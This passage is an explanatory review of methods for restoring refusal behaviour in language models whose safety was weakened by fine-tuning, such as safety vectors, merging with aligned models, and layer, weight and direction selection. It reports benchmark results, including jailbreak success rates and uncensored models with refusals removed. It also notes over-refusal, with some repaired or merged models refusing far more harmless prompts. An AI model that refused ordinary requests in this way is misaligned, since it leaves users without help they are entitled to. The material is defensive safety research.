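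### Other languages and the customer's task

Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated CATQA into Chinese and Vietnamese and tested the models trained on Chinese and English Alpaca. The aligned model was already less safe in these languages than in English, complying with 15.32% of the Chinese questions and 10.20% of the Vietnamese ones. After LoRA, RESTA lowered harmful compliance from 53.59% to 27.39% in Vietnamese and from 55.13% to 37.78% in Chinese. This closed 60% of the gap to the aligned model in Vietnamese and 44% in Chinese, compared with 63% for the same two models in English. A safety vector made from English questions seems to carry over almost fully to Vietnamese and less well to Chinese.

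Adding the safety vector after full fine-tuning reduced harmful compliance in Vietnamese from 45.46% to 24.09%. The paper also reports a fall from 51.93% to 27.39% in Chinese, but that result is unreliable. All the figures for that setting after adding the vector are identical to the Vietnamese LoRA ones, which looks like a copying error.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that RESTA reduced performance on the customer's task by 2.41% of the fine-tuned model's score after LoRA and by 0.47% after full fine-tuning. But the customer fine-tuned the model to improve on the aligned model, so it makes more sense to measure how much of that improvement is left. On the Chinese task, for example, LoRA raised accuracy from 61.4% to 65.0%, and RESTA lowered it to 64.2%, a loss of 22% of the gain. Averaged over the five tasks, RESTA removed about a fifth of the gain after LoRA and about 1% after full fine-tuning.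 Some of these differences are tiny in absolute terms. After LoRA, the drop on the coding test was two problems out of 164.

### Objections to the original experiment

The most obvious problem is that Bhardwaj and colleagues built the safety vector partly from test questions. They trained the unaligned copy on 100 CATQA questions that a compromised model had answered, and they don't mention removing these questions before testing on CATQA. The gains on the three other test sets suggest that RESTA doesn't depend on this overlap in questions, though some of the topics are also shared.

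The study also doesn't count false refusals. If half strength was too much for some of the models, they might have become safer by refusing more of everything. On DangerousQA, after full fine-tuning, the repaired models complied less often than the aligned model (0.75% against 1.51%). Too strong a vector could produce that gap, but with 200 questions it amounts to one or two answers. The task scores are some evidence against excessive refusal, because a model that refused maths problems would lose points. But maths problems look nothing like harmful requests, so they are a poor test of whether a model refuses too much.

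The judge adds some uncertainty too, because GPT-4's content filter blocked some of the grading requests and the scores leave those answers out. The whole study also used one fairly small model, which Bhardwaj and colleagues name as a limitation, along with the lack of an extensive search over γ and *p*.

### Replications with other safety vectors

In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested RESTA on the same Llama-2 model with full fine-tuning, but made the unaligned copy from a separate dataset, BeaverTails, and used a different judge. On CATQA, RESTA reduced harmful compliance from 21.2% to 0.7% for a model trained on maths, from 35.5% to 0.3% for one trained on code, and from 10.9% to 1.1% for one trained on Chinese Alpaca. These reductions are larger than in the original study, so the effect doesn't require a safety vector made from the test questions.

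RESTA also helped against jailbreaks, which the original tests did not measure. For the maths model, it lowered the share of harmful answers from 64.8% to 23.0%, compared with 17.0% for the aligned model. The Chinese model's share was 11.1%, lower than the aligned model's, so RESTA may again have overshot. Adding DARE changed average safety on ordinary harmful questions by only about 0.1 percentage points.

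RESTA reduced task performance more than it had in the original study. Accuracy fell from 43.1% to 41.9% on maths, from 19.0% to 14.9% on code and from 36.9% to 33.0% on a general knowledge test in Chinese. Wu and colleagues plotted task performance against safety and found that performance fell little at first and more as the model became safer, especially on code and Chinese.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, found much larger losses in accuracy. They rebuilt RESTA as a baseline for their own method and applied it to four chat models after LoRA training on GSM8K or PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers to harmful requests from the DirectHarm test set. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning was lost in the repair.

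| Model and task | Harmful compliance (%): aligned → compromised → repaired | Task accuracy (%): aligned → compromised → repaired | Share of gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 5.0 → 27.8 → 7.5 | 22.7 → 27.4 → 24.9 | 52% |
| Llama-2-7B, biomedical | 5.0 → 12.5 → 5.8 | 55.2 → 72.6 → 57.1 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 11.3 → 28.3 → 11.9 | 73.8 → 78.2 → 74.2 | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | 11.3 → 23.5 → 10.3 | 74.4 → 78.8 → 75.7 | 70% |
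| Qwen-2-7B, maths | 18.2 → 25.3 → 18.8 | 58.4 → 70.1 → 60.7 | 80% |
| Qwen-2-7B, biomedical | 18.2 → 26.0 → 18.5 | 73.6 → 79.6 → 75.8 | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 14.2 → 22.1 → 18.3 | 54.6 → 77.0 → 56.3 | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | 14.2 → 20.2 → 15.7 | 73.2 → 78.8 → 74.2 | 82% |

In most rows, the repaired model is close to the aligned model in both safety and skill, so a customer could get almost the same result by using the aligned model instead of the fine-tuned one. RESTA mainly reduced performance on the newly learned task. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by little more than a point at most.

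DARE may explain part of it. Djuhera and colleagues tried keeping only 10% to 50% of the entries, compared with 70% in the original study. They found that DARE made the models safer than plain addition did but reduced task performance more, and that keeping fewer entries made this trade-off worse.

The Qwen models also regained less safety than the table suggests. On HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful requests, harmful compliance by the Qwen-2 model trained on biomedical questions rose slightly after the repair, from 13.2% to 14.8%. This may be because the unaligned Qwen copies kept more of the original safety training than the Llama copies did, so the safety vector contained less of it. When the researchers made the copies from HarmfulQA questions, the Qwen copies gave harmful answers to only 72% to 77% of DirectHarm requests, compared with 94% to 96% for the Llama copies.

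In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that RESTA worked better on Qwen than on Llama, the opposite of the earlier results. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to sort news articles by topic. After RESTA, Qwen's refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, rose from 9% to 99%, and its accuracy on the news task went from 91% to 92%. Llama's refusals rose from 4% to only 51%, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 69%. On a harder task, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers, Llama's accuracy fell from 63% to 25%. The fine-tuning data apparently included harmful examples, which makes this a harsher test than the others. Still, the reversal suggests that how researchers make the safety vector and what strength they choose matter more than the model family.

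### Choosing the strength

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested plain safety-vector addition on models they had trained for one epoch with LoRA. They made their safety vector differently, by giving the aligned model extra training on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, then subtracting the original weights from the result. This vector presumably includes some helpfulness, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had tried to keep out.

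Adding the safety vector restored many of the lost refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests from 51.9% to 72.8% in the model trained on legal data and from 51.1% to 71.1% in the model trained on code, compared with 80.3% for the aligned model. Training the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on code cut its rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, and the safety vector raised it to 68.0%. Seth and colleagues caution that each figure comes from a single run.

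A case study with a medical assistant shows that the results depend heavily on the strength, γ. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations lowered its refusals on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding the safety vector at γ = 0.2 raised refusals to 72.0% and lowered accuracy on medical exam questions only from 50.6% to 50.0%. The library's version of RESTA, at γ = 0.3, raised HarmBench refusals to only 60.0% and cut medical accuracy to 46.5%. It also reduced refusals on AdvBench from 81.5% to 76.5%.

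In a separate run at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options. According to the derivation, too much of the safety vector should make a model refuse too readily. Although the weights still added up as the formula requires, the model refused far less, probably because such a large edit had damaged its ability to respond sensibly at all.

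The safety vector may have overshot in the expected way in the mildest case, Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths. After this training, the model still refused 77.5% of harmful requests, and adding the vector raised this to 96.7%, well above the aligned model's 80.3%. The extra refusals could be a real improvement, since the aligned model answered about a fifth of these requests, or they could come from a general tendency to refuse. The researchers' library includes OR-Bench-Hard, which could be used to distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives no false-refusal rates for the repaired models.

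## Can merging with a safer model do the same job?

Averaging the weights of a compromised model with those of the aligned model it came from can restore many of its refusals. The customer already has both sets of weights and needs no harmful training examples or unaligned copy. But averaging shrinks every change that fine-tuning made, including the ones the customer wanted, so it works well only if refusals return before the new skill fades.

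### The algebra of averaging

A weighted average keeps a share *w* of the compromised model and takes the rest from its aligned ancestor:

θ(merged) = (1 − *w*)θ(aligned) + *w*θ(compromised) = θ(aligned) + *w*τ

Here τ is the customer's task vector, so the merged model is just the aligned model with a smaller dose of the same fine-tuning. The derivation of RESTA split τ into a useful shift *t* and a loss of safety, −λ*v*. With that split, the merge becomes:

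θ(merged) = θ(aligned) + *wt* − *w*λ*v*

Merging with a safer model shrinks the useful changes from fine-tuning and the damage to safety by the same factor, whereas adding an accurate safety vector changes only the damage.

In the two-weight example, the aligned model is (1, 1) and the compromised model is (3, 0.4). Merging them halfway gives (2, 0.7), which undoes half the damage but gives up half the task gain. Applying half of the safety vector to the compromised model gave (3, 0.9). To raise the refusal weight to 0.9 by merging, the customer would have to set *w* to one sixth, which would lower the task weight to about 1.33.

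Merging has a clear advantage in this example because it can't overshoot. The refusal weight always stays between 0.4 and 1, and at *w* = 0 the customer gets the aligned model back. A safety vector has no such limit, and at full strength it wrecked the medical assistant in tests by Seth and colleagues.

There is also some theory on why the average of two networks works at all. Song and Zheng explain that models fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to lie in one basin, a region of weights where the loss (the training error) stays low along the straight line between them. For a halfway merge, they give this bound:

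loss(halfway) ≤ average of the two losses + (*C*/8) × (distance between the two models)²

*C* is an upper bound on how sharply the loss curves. The distance between a compromised model and its ancestor is the length of the task vector, so the guarantee is stronger for a light fine-tune than for a heavy one. But it is weak for the customer. Even if the last term is zero, the merged model's loss on the customer's task could be midway between its parents' losses, which would mean losing half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

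### Merging without any safety data

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested the repair on the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on four harmless tasks: step-by-step reasoning, medical advice, writing code and calling software tools. They repeated each run with three random seeds and merged the results with the aligned model. To choose *w*, they tried every value from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that did best on held-out examples of the customer's task, without considering safety scores.

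The table shows the results for plain averaging. Each cell lists results for the aligned, fine-tuned and merged models, in that order. WildGuard, a trained classifier, labelled the answers to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI. The task score is accuracy for reasoning and the share of problems solved within ten attempts for code. For the other two tasks, it measures how closely answers resemble reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

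| Model and task | Task score | Harmful compliance, AdvBench (%) | Harmful compliance, HEx-PHI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, reasoning | 61.3 → 67.8 → 69.2 | 0.0 → 4.3 → 0.6 | 1.2 → 12.4 → 6.4 |
| Llama, medical | 52.4 → 57.1 → 57.4 | 0.0 → 30.1 → 0.3 | 1.2 → 38.9 → 4.1 |
| Llama, code | 71.6 → 74.2 → 75.3 | 0.0 → 2.3 → 0.7 | 1.2 → 11.7 → 4.3 |
| Llama, tools | 89.8 → 89.9 → 92.7 | 0.0 → 0.8 → 0.8 | 1.2 → 3.5 → 2.4 |
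| Gemma, reasoning | 29.0 → 39.2 → 40.1 | 0.6 → 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.5 → 0.0 |
| Gemma, medical | 51.5 → 52.5 → 52.4 | 0.6 → 1.4 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 1.9 → 1.2 |
| Gemma, code | 52.0 → 52.6 → 53.0 | 0.6 → 2.8 → 1.7 | 0.0 → 5.8 → 3.0 |
| Gemma, tools | 72.8 → 88.0 → 87.9 | 0.6 → 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.0 → 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2 → 65.9 → 67.0 | 0.4 → 2.4 → 1.0 | 9.1 → 17.9 → 12.3 |
| Qwen, medical | 52.7 → 57.5 → 57.2 | 0.4 → 0.8 → 0.5 | 9.1 → 12.4 → 11.1 |
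| Qwen, code | 85.9 → 88.1 → 89.4 | 0.4 → 0.6 → 0.3 | 9.1 → 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen, tools | 93.6 → 93.7 → 94.9 | 0.4 → 0.6 → 0.1 | 9.1 → 8.1 → 9.4 |

In five of the twelve settings, fine-tuning raised harmful compliance on HEx-PHI by more than five percentage points. Merging reversed between 47% and 92% of that increase. The merged model beat the fine-tuned one on the task in nine of the twelve settings, and in the worst case (Gemma on medical advice) it lost about a tenth of the gain from fine-tuning.

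That is much better than the algebra suggests. It also compares well with RESTA, which removed more than half of the task gain in every test by Djuhera and colleagues, although those tests used different tasks and mostly different models. This is probably because task scores don't rise in proportion to the change in weights. Farn and colleagues found that their models did better partway through training than at the end, and they mostly report checkpoints from after 500 steps. If even these checkpoints were slightly past their best point, a step back toward the aligned model would improve the task score as well as the refusals. The researchers chose *w* for its task score, which would favor such a step.

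They also tried dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep training from changing a model too much, but neither was a reliable substitute. On Llama's reasoning task, harmful compliance on HEx-PHI rose from 12.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 36.0% with dropout and 30.7% with weight decay.

Merging also helped in versions of Qwen and Gemma with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. It restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow detailed instructions, too. This makes sense because averaging partly reverses every change from fine-tuning, not only those related to safety. But merging didn't improve safety at all for some categories of harmful request, and Farn and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks or count false refusals.

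### How fast the damage shrinks

The ratios Farn and colleagues chose happened to suit both goals. A larger experiment shows how refusals change across the full range of mixes between two models. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three aligned ones (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). They added either a maths skill or the task vector of an "uncensored" model, a public version with its refusals removed, using four merging methods and five strengths. They then tested each merged model on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, counting an answer as harmful only if two classifiers both flagged it.

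The study is about adding skills rather than repairing models, but the arithmetic is the same. Adding 60% of a task vector to an aligned model gives exactly the weights of a merge with *w* = 0.6. The table shows three of the series, all using plain task-vector addition.

| Harmful compliance (%) by share of the fine-tuning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
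| Llama, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Mistral, maths | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

At *w* = 0.6, 38% of the added harmful compliance remains in Llama and 65% in Qwen. If the added compliance fell in proportion to the merge weights, 60% would remain, so Llama recovers more than proportionally, while Qwen's recovery is roughly proportional.

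The Mistral row is the most relevant to a customer, because it shows a harmless fine-tune that weakened refusals, and it is also the worst result for merging. Removing 40% of the fine-tuning update restores almost none of the lost refusals, and removing 60% restores only about a fifth. Getting most of them back requires removing around 80%. Merging can therefore do better or worse than the algebra suggests, depending on how quickly refusals return as more of the update is removed.

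Maths training didn't weaken refusals in the other two models. It seemed to make them safer, with Qwen's rate falling from 19.5% to about 10%, but Ma and colleagues traced most of this change to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text.

### Choosing a safe partner

The model merged in has to be the aligned version, because merging a chat model with its pre-trained base makes it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and performance on a toxicity test fell toward the base model's level as the base's share of the merge grew.

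A fine-tuned model can also be merged with a safer model that isn't its ancestor. This matters because a medical or legal specialist trained directly from a base model may never have had a safe ancestor. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between the specialist's task vector and the weight changes from alignment training. They report that the resulting specialists are safer and remain useful. If both sets of changes start from the same base, this amounts to averaging the specialist with an aligned model trained from that base. The aligned model adds safety training that the specialist never had, which scaling down the specialist's own fine-tuning could not do.

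In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging models from different sources can also reduce safety, because one misaligned model can compromise a merge with aligned ones. In the two-weight example, averaging a safe specialist at (3, 1) with an unaligned model at (1, 0) gives (2, 0.5), which halves the specialist's refusal weight. Hammoud and colleagues address this by optimising the merge with synthetic safety data, but Ma and colleagues note that the optimisation has to be redone for every new merge.

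More elaborate merging methods don't remove the risk. Ma and colleagues compared four methods: plain addition, averaging, TIES (which trims small weight changes and resolves conflicts between their signs), and TIES combined with DARE. All four gave nearly the same rate of harmful compliance. With the full uncensored task vector, the rate reached about 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama.

A safe partner can also have weaknesses that direct requests don't reveal. Ma and colleagues tested jailbreak versions of 50 of the requests. Maths merges of Qwen that had answered few direct harmful requests gave harmful answers to 66% to 76% of the jailbreaks, compared with 22% to 24% for similar merges of Llama. A merge of Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 2% of direct requests, the lowest rate of all, but to 60% of the jailbreaks. The original Gemma's jailbreak rate was 64%, so the merge hadn't caused the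 weakness. A customer who averages a compromised model with an ancestor like Gemma can expect to regain its refusals of direct requests but also to inherit its weakness to jailbreaks.

### Mitigations that held and failed

If part of a donor model's task vector is harmful, it may be possible to remove that part before merging. Ma and colleagues' method, SubSafe-Merge, compares the aligned model with a copy that has had the refusal direction removed from its weights. It then removes the components of the donor's task vector that lie along the main directions of that difference. This leaves the rest of the task vector at full strength, whereas averaging would shrink the whole vector.

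SubSafe-Merge worked when the donor's refusals had been removed by the same method as the copy's. With 60% of the uncensored task vector added, harmful compliance fell from 46.0% to 18.2% on Qwen and from 30.7% to 18.0% on Llama, about the level of the aligned models. Accuracy on maths problems barely changed. SafeMERGE, the layer-by-layer method from Djuhera and colleagues, did equally well on Qwen. Diluting the task vector to 20% left harmful compliance at 26.8%. On Mistral, SubSafe-Merge reduced the rate only from 59.0% to 48.0%, because the aligned Mistral already complied with 48.3% of harmful requests.

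The method failed on a donor that had lost its refusals through ordinary training. Harmful compliance fell only from 47% to 45%, because almost none of that donor's task vector lay along the directions being removed. Another donor's task vector partially overlapped with those directions, and the method achieved a partial repair, reducing harmful compliance from 62% to 42%.

The most telling failure involved Alpaca, which had weakened Llama's refusals in the frozen-probe study. Merging with an Alpaca fine-tune raised Qwen's harmful compliance from 20% to 28%, and with SubSafe-Merge it was still 29%. Only 3.4% of the Alpaca update, measured by its squared size, lay along the directions SubSafe-Merge removes, so the damage from this harmless data seems to lie mostly elsewhere. That is also a problem for RESTA's derivation, which treats the damage as a negative multiple of the safety vector.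 Adding a safety vector might still increase refusals by a different route, but it would then compensate for the damage rather than reverse it.

### Refusal that crowds out judgement

Merging with a model trained specifically to refuse can produce a different fault. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model, to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale, and another copy to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two in equal shares using four standard methods.

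| Model | Harm grading accuracy (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

All the merged models kept refusing but lost the ability to grade. They also refused about three to four times as many harmless prompts as the original Gemma did, so counting refusals alone makes merging look more successful than it was.

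Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse in grading to the difference in size between the two updates. The refusal update was four to five times as large in each layer, partly because its training set had about 262,000 examples and the grading set had 9,000. The two updates were almost at right angles, so they didn't directly oppose each other. To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples. Grading still collapsed under three of the four methods, to 10.5% or less. Under DARE with TIES it recovered to 20.0%, but refusal of jailbreaks dropped to 29.2%. Size therefore matters, but it can't fully explain the collapse. A cleaner test would be to merge the original pair after scaling both updates to the same size, which the researchers leave for later work.

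The paper describes the result as a loss of harm recognition, which may overstate it. Random guessing among four grades would score about 25% if the grades were equally common, and most of the merged models score far below that, so they were probably refusing or answering in another format instead of giving wrong grades. Their activations may still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, as in the frozen-probe study.

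Merging for alignment can also cause a model's text to degenerate, even when overall performance seems to improve. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports this in a study of sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

### When averaging is enough

Averaging the model's weights with those of its aligned ancestor is the sensible first thing to try after a light, harmless fine-tune. It involves only one update, so a large refusal update can't overwhelm a small task update, and the result can't easily become more prone to refuse than the ancestor was. It fails when the ancestor was itself unsafe, or when most of the damage persists until most of the fine-tuning has been undone, and both were true of Mistral.

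The ratio needs to be chosen more carefully than Farn and colleagues chose it. On Llama's medical task, they tried SLERP, which blends weights along an arc instead of a straight line. It scored half a point higher on the task than plain averaging, but its harmful compliance on HEx-PHI was 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for plain averaging. This gap is more likely due to the ratio than to the arc, because Choudhary and colleagues found that SLERP reduces to plain averaging when two sets of weights are nearly parallel, as they usually are after a light fine-tune. The search probably picked a larger *w* for SLERP because the task score was slightly better there. A customer could avoid this by measuring harmful compliance at all nine ratios and giving up the half point.

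## Can the part of the weights that carries safety be isolated?

Averaging shrinks the customer's whole update, and RESTA adds a safety vector to the whole model. Both change weights that may have little to do with refusals, which can weaken the skill the customer trained into the model. Selective repairs aim to change only the part of the weights that carries safety. SafeMERGE selects layers, IRR selects individual weights, and LSSF selects directions within each weight matrix. In the papers that introduced them, all three generally preserved more of the new skill than RESTA did. It is less clear whether they did so because safety occupies a separate part of the weights.

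### Two forerunners

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced a projection that SafeMERGE later borrowed. For each weight matrix that LoRA has changed, they take the difference between the aligned and unaligned versions:

*V* = *W*(aligned) − *W*(unaligned)

They assume that this difference represents safety. An exact projection onto its output directions is *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ, which requires a slow matrix inversion, so they also offer a shortcut that takes about 1/250 of the time:

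*C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖

Here *V*ᵀ is *V* with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖*V*‖ is the square root of the sum of *V*'s squared entries. Safe LoRA replaces the update Δ*W* with *C*Δ*W*, but only in layers where the two have a low cosine similarity. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed this replacement in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

The shortcut shrinks the update as well as projecting it. It multiplies each output direction of *V* by the square of its singular value divided by ‖*V*‖. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the average multiplier is the typical (root-mean-square) size of an entry of *V*, which is far below 1. Safe LoRA therefore probably comes close to resetting the selected layers to their aligned state. Consistent with this, when Wu and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to Llama-2 after full fine-tuning on maths, its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.6%, close to the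 22.7% that Djuhera and colleagues measured for the original Llama-2. The safety scores also came within 0.04 percentage points of the original model's.

The exact projection has the opposite problem. If *V* is square and has no zero singular values, the formula gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

In *A safety realignment framework for large language models via subspace-oriented model fusion*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to learn the safety-related part from data. Their method, SOMF, gives each entry of the customer's task vector a probability of being kept, trains these probabilities on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and adds the surviving entries to the aligned model. They report restored safety without a notable loss on maths, code or instructions in three languages. But SOMF trains one number for every entry in the task vector, so it is closer to another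 round of safety training than to simple arithmetic.

### SafeMERGE and the choice of layers

SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's shortcut to decide which layers need repair, but repairs them differently. Djuhera and colleagues first train a second LoRA update on harmful requests paired with safe answers. They tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the version that gave the fewest harmful answers. The same safe model can be used for many customers because it doesn't depend on their tasks.

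Next, SafeMERGE scores each layer of the customer's update, Δ*W*(task), by how much its direction changes under the projection:

ρ = cos(Δ*W*(task), *C*Δ*W*(task))

If ρ is below a threshold τ, SafeMERGE blends that layer's update with the safe model's:

Δ*W*(merged) = αΔ*W*(task) + (1 − α)Δ*W*(safe)

All other layers keep the customer's update unchanged. Suppose the safety difference in some layer has only one output direction, north. Projecting an update that points equally north and east keeps only its northern part, so ρ is about 0.71. SafeMERGE would merge this layer at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.65. The best threshold varied little between models, from 0.65 for Qwen-2 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1. Raising the threshold improved safety but reduced task performance.

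The table compares SafeMERGE with Safe LoRA on the models and DirectHarm requests that Djuhera and colleagues also used for RESTA. Each cell gives the results for the compromised model, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, in that order.

| Model and task | Harmful compliance (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 27.8 / 10.2 / 7.5 | 27.4 / 26.2 / 27.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, biomedical | 12.5 / 10.7 / 8.1 | 72.6 / 71.4 / 72.2 |
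| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 28.3 / 15.1 / 8.8 | 78.2 / 77.9 / 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | 23.5 / 16.7 / 9.1 | 78.8 / 78.3 / 79.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B, maths | 25.3 / 22.3 / 8.2 | 70.1 / 74.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2-7B, biomedical | 26.0 / 19.5 / 8.5 | 79.6 / 82.8 / 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 22.1 / 19.4 / 10.1 | 77.0 / 78.1 / 78.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | 20.2 / 17.1 / 11.1 | 78.8 / 79.1 / 79.5 |

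SafeMERGE raised task accuracy in six of the eight tests and never lowered it by more than 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy was 2 to 22 points higher than with RESTA. Harmful compliance was lower than with RESTA in six tests, the same in one and higher in one (Llama-2 on biomedical questions).

These results are good, but they give little evidence about whether the projection isolates the part of the weights that carries safety. In six of the eight tests, the repaired model complied with fewer harmful requests than the aligned model had before any fine-tuning, which restoring the original safety can't explain. The extra safety presumably came from the safe model, which had received training that the aligned model had not.

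The score also can't distinguish an update from its opposite, because reversing the sign of an update reverses the sign of its projection too and leaves ρ unchanged. In the example, an update that points due south scores a perfect 1. An update that exactly undid the alignment training would therefore score the same as one that strengthened it. The threshold can catch updates that are orthogonal to the safety direction but not ones opposed to it, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as catching both.

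Choosing layers by Euclidean distance instead of the score, which doesn't count how large a change is, reduced Llama-3.1's harmful compliance after maths training only to 17.4% and lowered its maths accuracy to 42.1%. The aligned model had scored 73.8% on the same problems, so this merge must have damaged the model's maths as well as undoing the customer's training. The comparison shows that the choice of layers matters. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would better test whether the alignment difference is what makes the choice good.

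### IRR and the choice of individual weights

Wu and colleagues developed IRR ("identify, remove and recalibrate") and used their replication of RESTA as a baseline. IRR goes through the customer's task vector one weight at a time.

It first looks for changes that oppose the safety vector. If safety training raised a weight and the customer's fine-tuning lowered it, or the reverse, that change is a candidate for removal. Sign alone is a crude test, since two unrelated updates would disagree on about half of all weights. IRR therefore also estimates how important each weight is for refusing:

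*F*ᵢ = average of (∂ log *p*(refusal | harmful request) / ∂θᵢ)²

This approximates the Fisher information. *F*ᵢ is large if a small change to weight *i* would strongly affect the probability of a refusal. IRR removes the candidate changes with the highest *F*ᵢ, which returns those weights to their values in the aligned model.

Some of the removed changes may have helped the customer's task, so IRR compensates by adjusting the weights it kept. It calculates these adjustments using the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the error depends on each pair of weights. If two weights have similar effects, adjusting one can make up for a change removed from the other.

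In the two-weight example, fine-tuning moved the model from (1, 1) to (3, 0.4). The fall in the second weight opposes the safety vector and matters for refusals, so IRR removes it. This gives the ideal model, (3, 1), without requiring a guess about how strongly to apply the safety vector. But if the customer's task had needed the second weight to fall, IRR would have removed a useful change.

Wu and colleagues tested IRR mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat after full fine-tuning. On the maths model, it reduced average harmful compliance on three sets of direct requests from 19.9% to 0.4% and lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 42.9%. On the code model, it reduced harmful compliance from 30.0% to 1.0% and left the coding score at 19.0%. RESTA was about as safe on these requests but lost more task performance, especially on code. IRR also did slightly better against jailbreaks on both models. On the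 model trained in Chinese, it kept all of the task performance but gave harmful answers to 14.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 11.1% for RESTA. (The scores for direct requests on that model are the same for both methods on all three test sets, which may be a copying error.)

In their most informative experiments, Wu and colleagues left out one step of IRR at a time. When they removed random changes instead of the identified ones, the model typically lost much more task performance for the same gain in jailbreak safety. It also lost much more when they skipped the sign test and relied on importance alone. Skipping the recalibration made little difference. So the safety vector seems to help tell harmful changes from useful ones, at least when IRR combines the vector's signs with a measure of importance for refusals.

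### LSSF and the choice of directions

In LSSF, Zhou and colleagues start with a safety vector like RESTA's and add only part of it. They make the vector by training the aligned model on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers and subtracting the resulting weights from the original ones. They suspect that such a vector contains a safety component and another that suppresses general ability.

To find the part of the weights that carries safety, LSSF runs the aligned model on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals and records the outputs of each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition of these outputs gives the directions along which they vary most. LSSF treats the leading directions as that matrix's safety subspace and uses them to edit the weights, although they are derived from activations.

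How many directions to keep differs from matrix to matrix. LSSF first computes each direction's share of the total squared singular values:

*p*ᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

LSSF then adds up −*p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, starting with the largest share, until the sum exceeds a chosen fraction η of the entropy, which is the total over all directions. Entropy is high when the shares are spread evenly and low when a few directions dominate. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first direction accounts for 31% of the entropy and the first two for 71%, so with η at 0.7, LSSF would keep two directions. A simpler rule that kept 70% of the squared singular values would keep one, because the entropy rule gives more weight to the smaller directions.

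If the columns of *U* are the directions kept, the repair is:

θ(repaired) = θ(compromised) + α*UU*ᵀ*v*

LSSF can also give the leading directions extra weight. In ablation tests on a fine-tuned model, the share of harmful requests that received safe responses approached 100% once η passed 0.8, and task performance fell only slightly.

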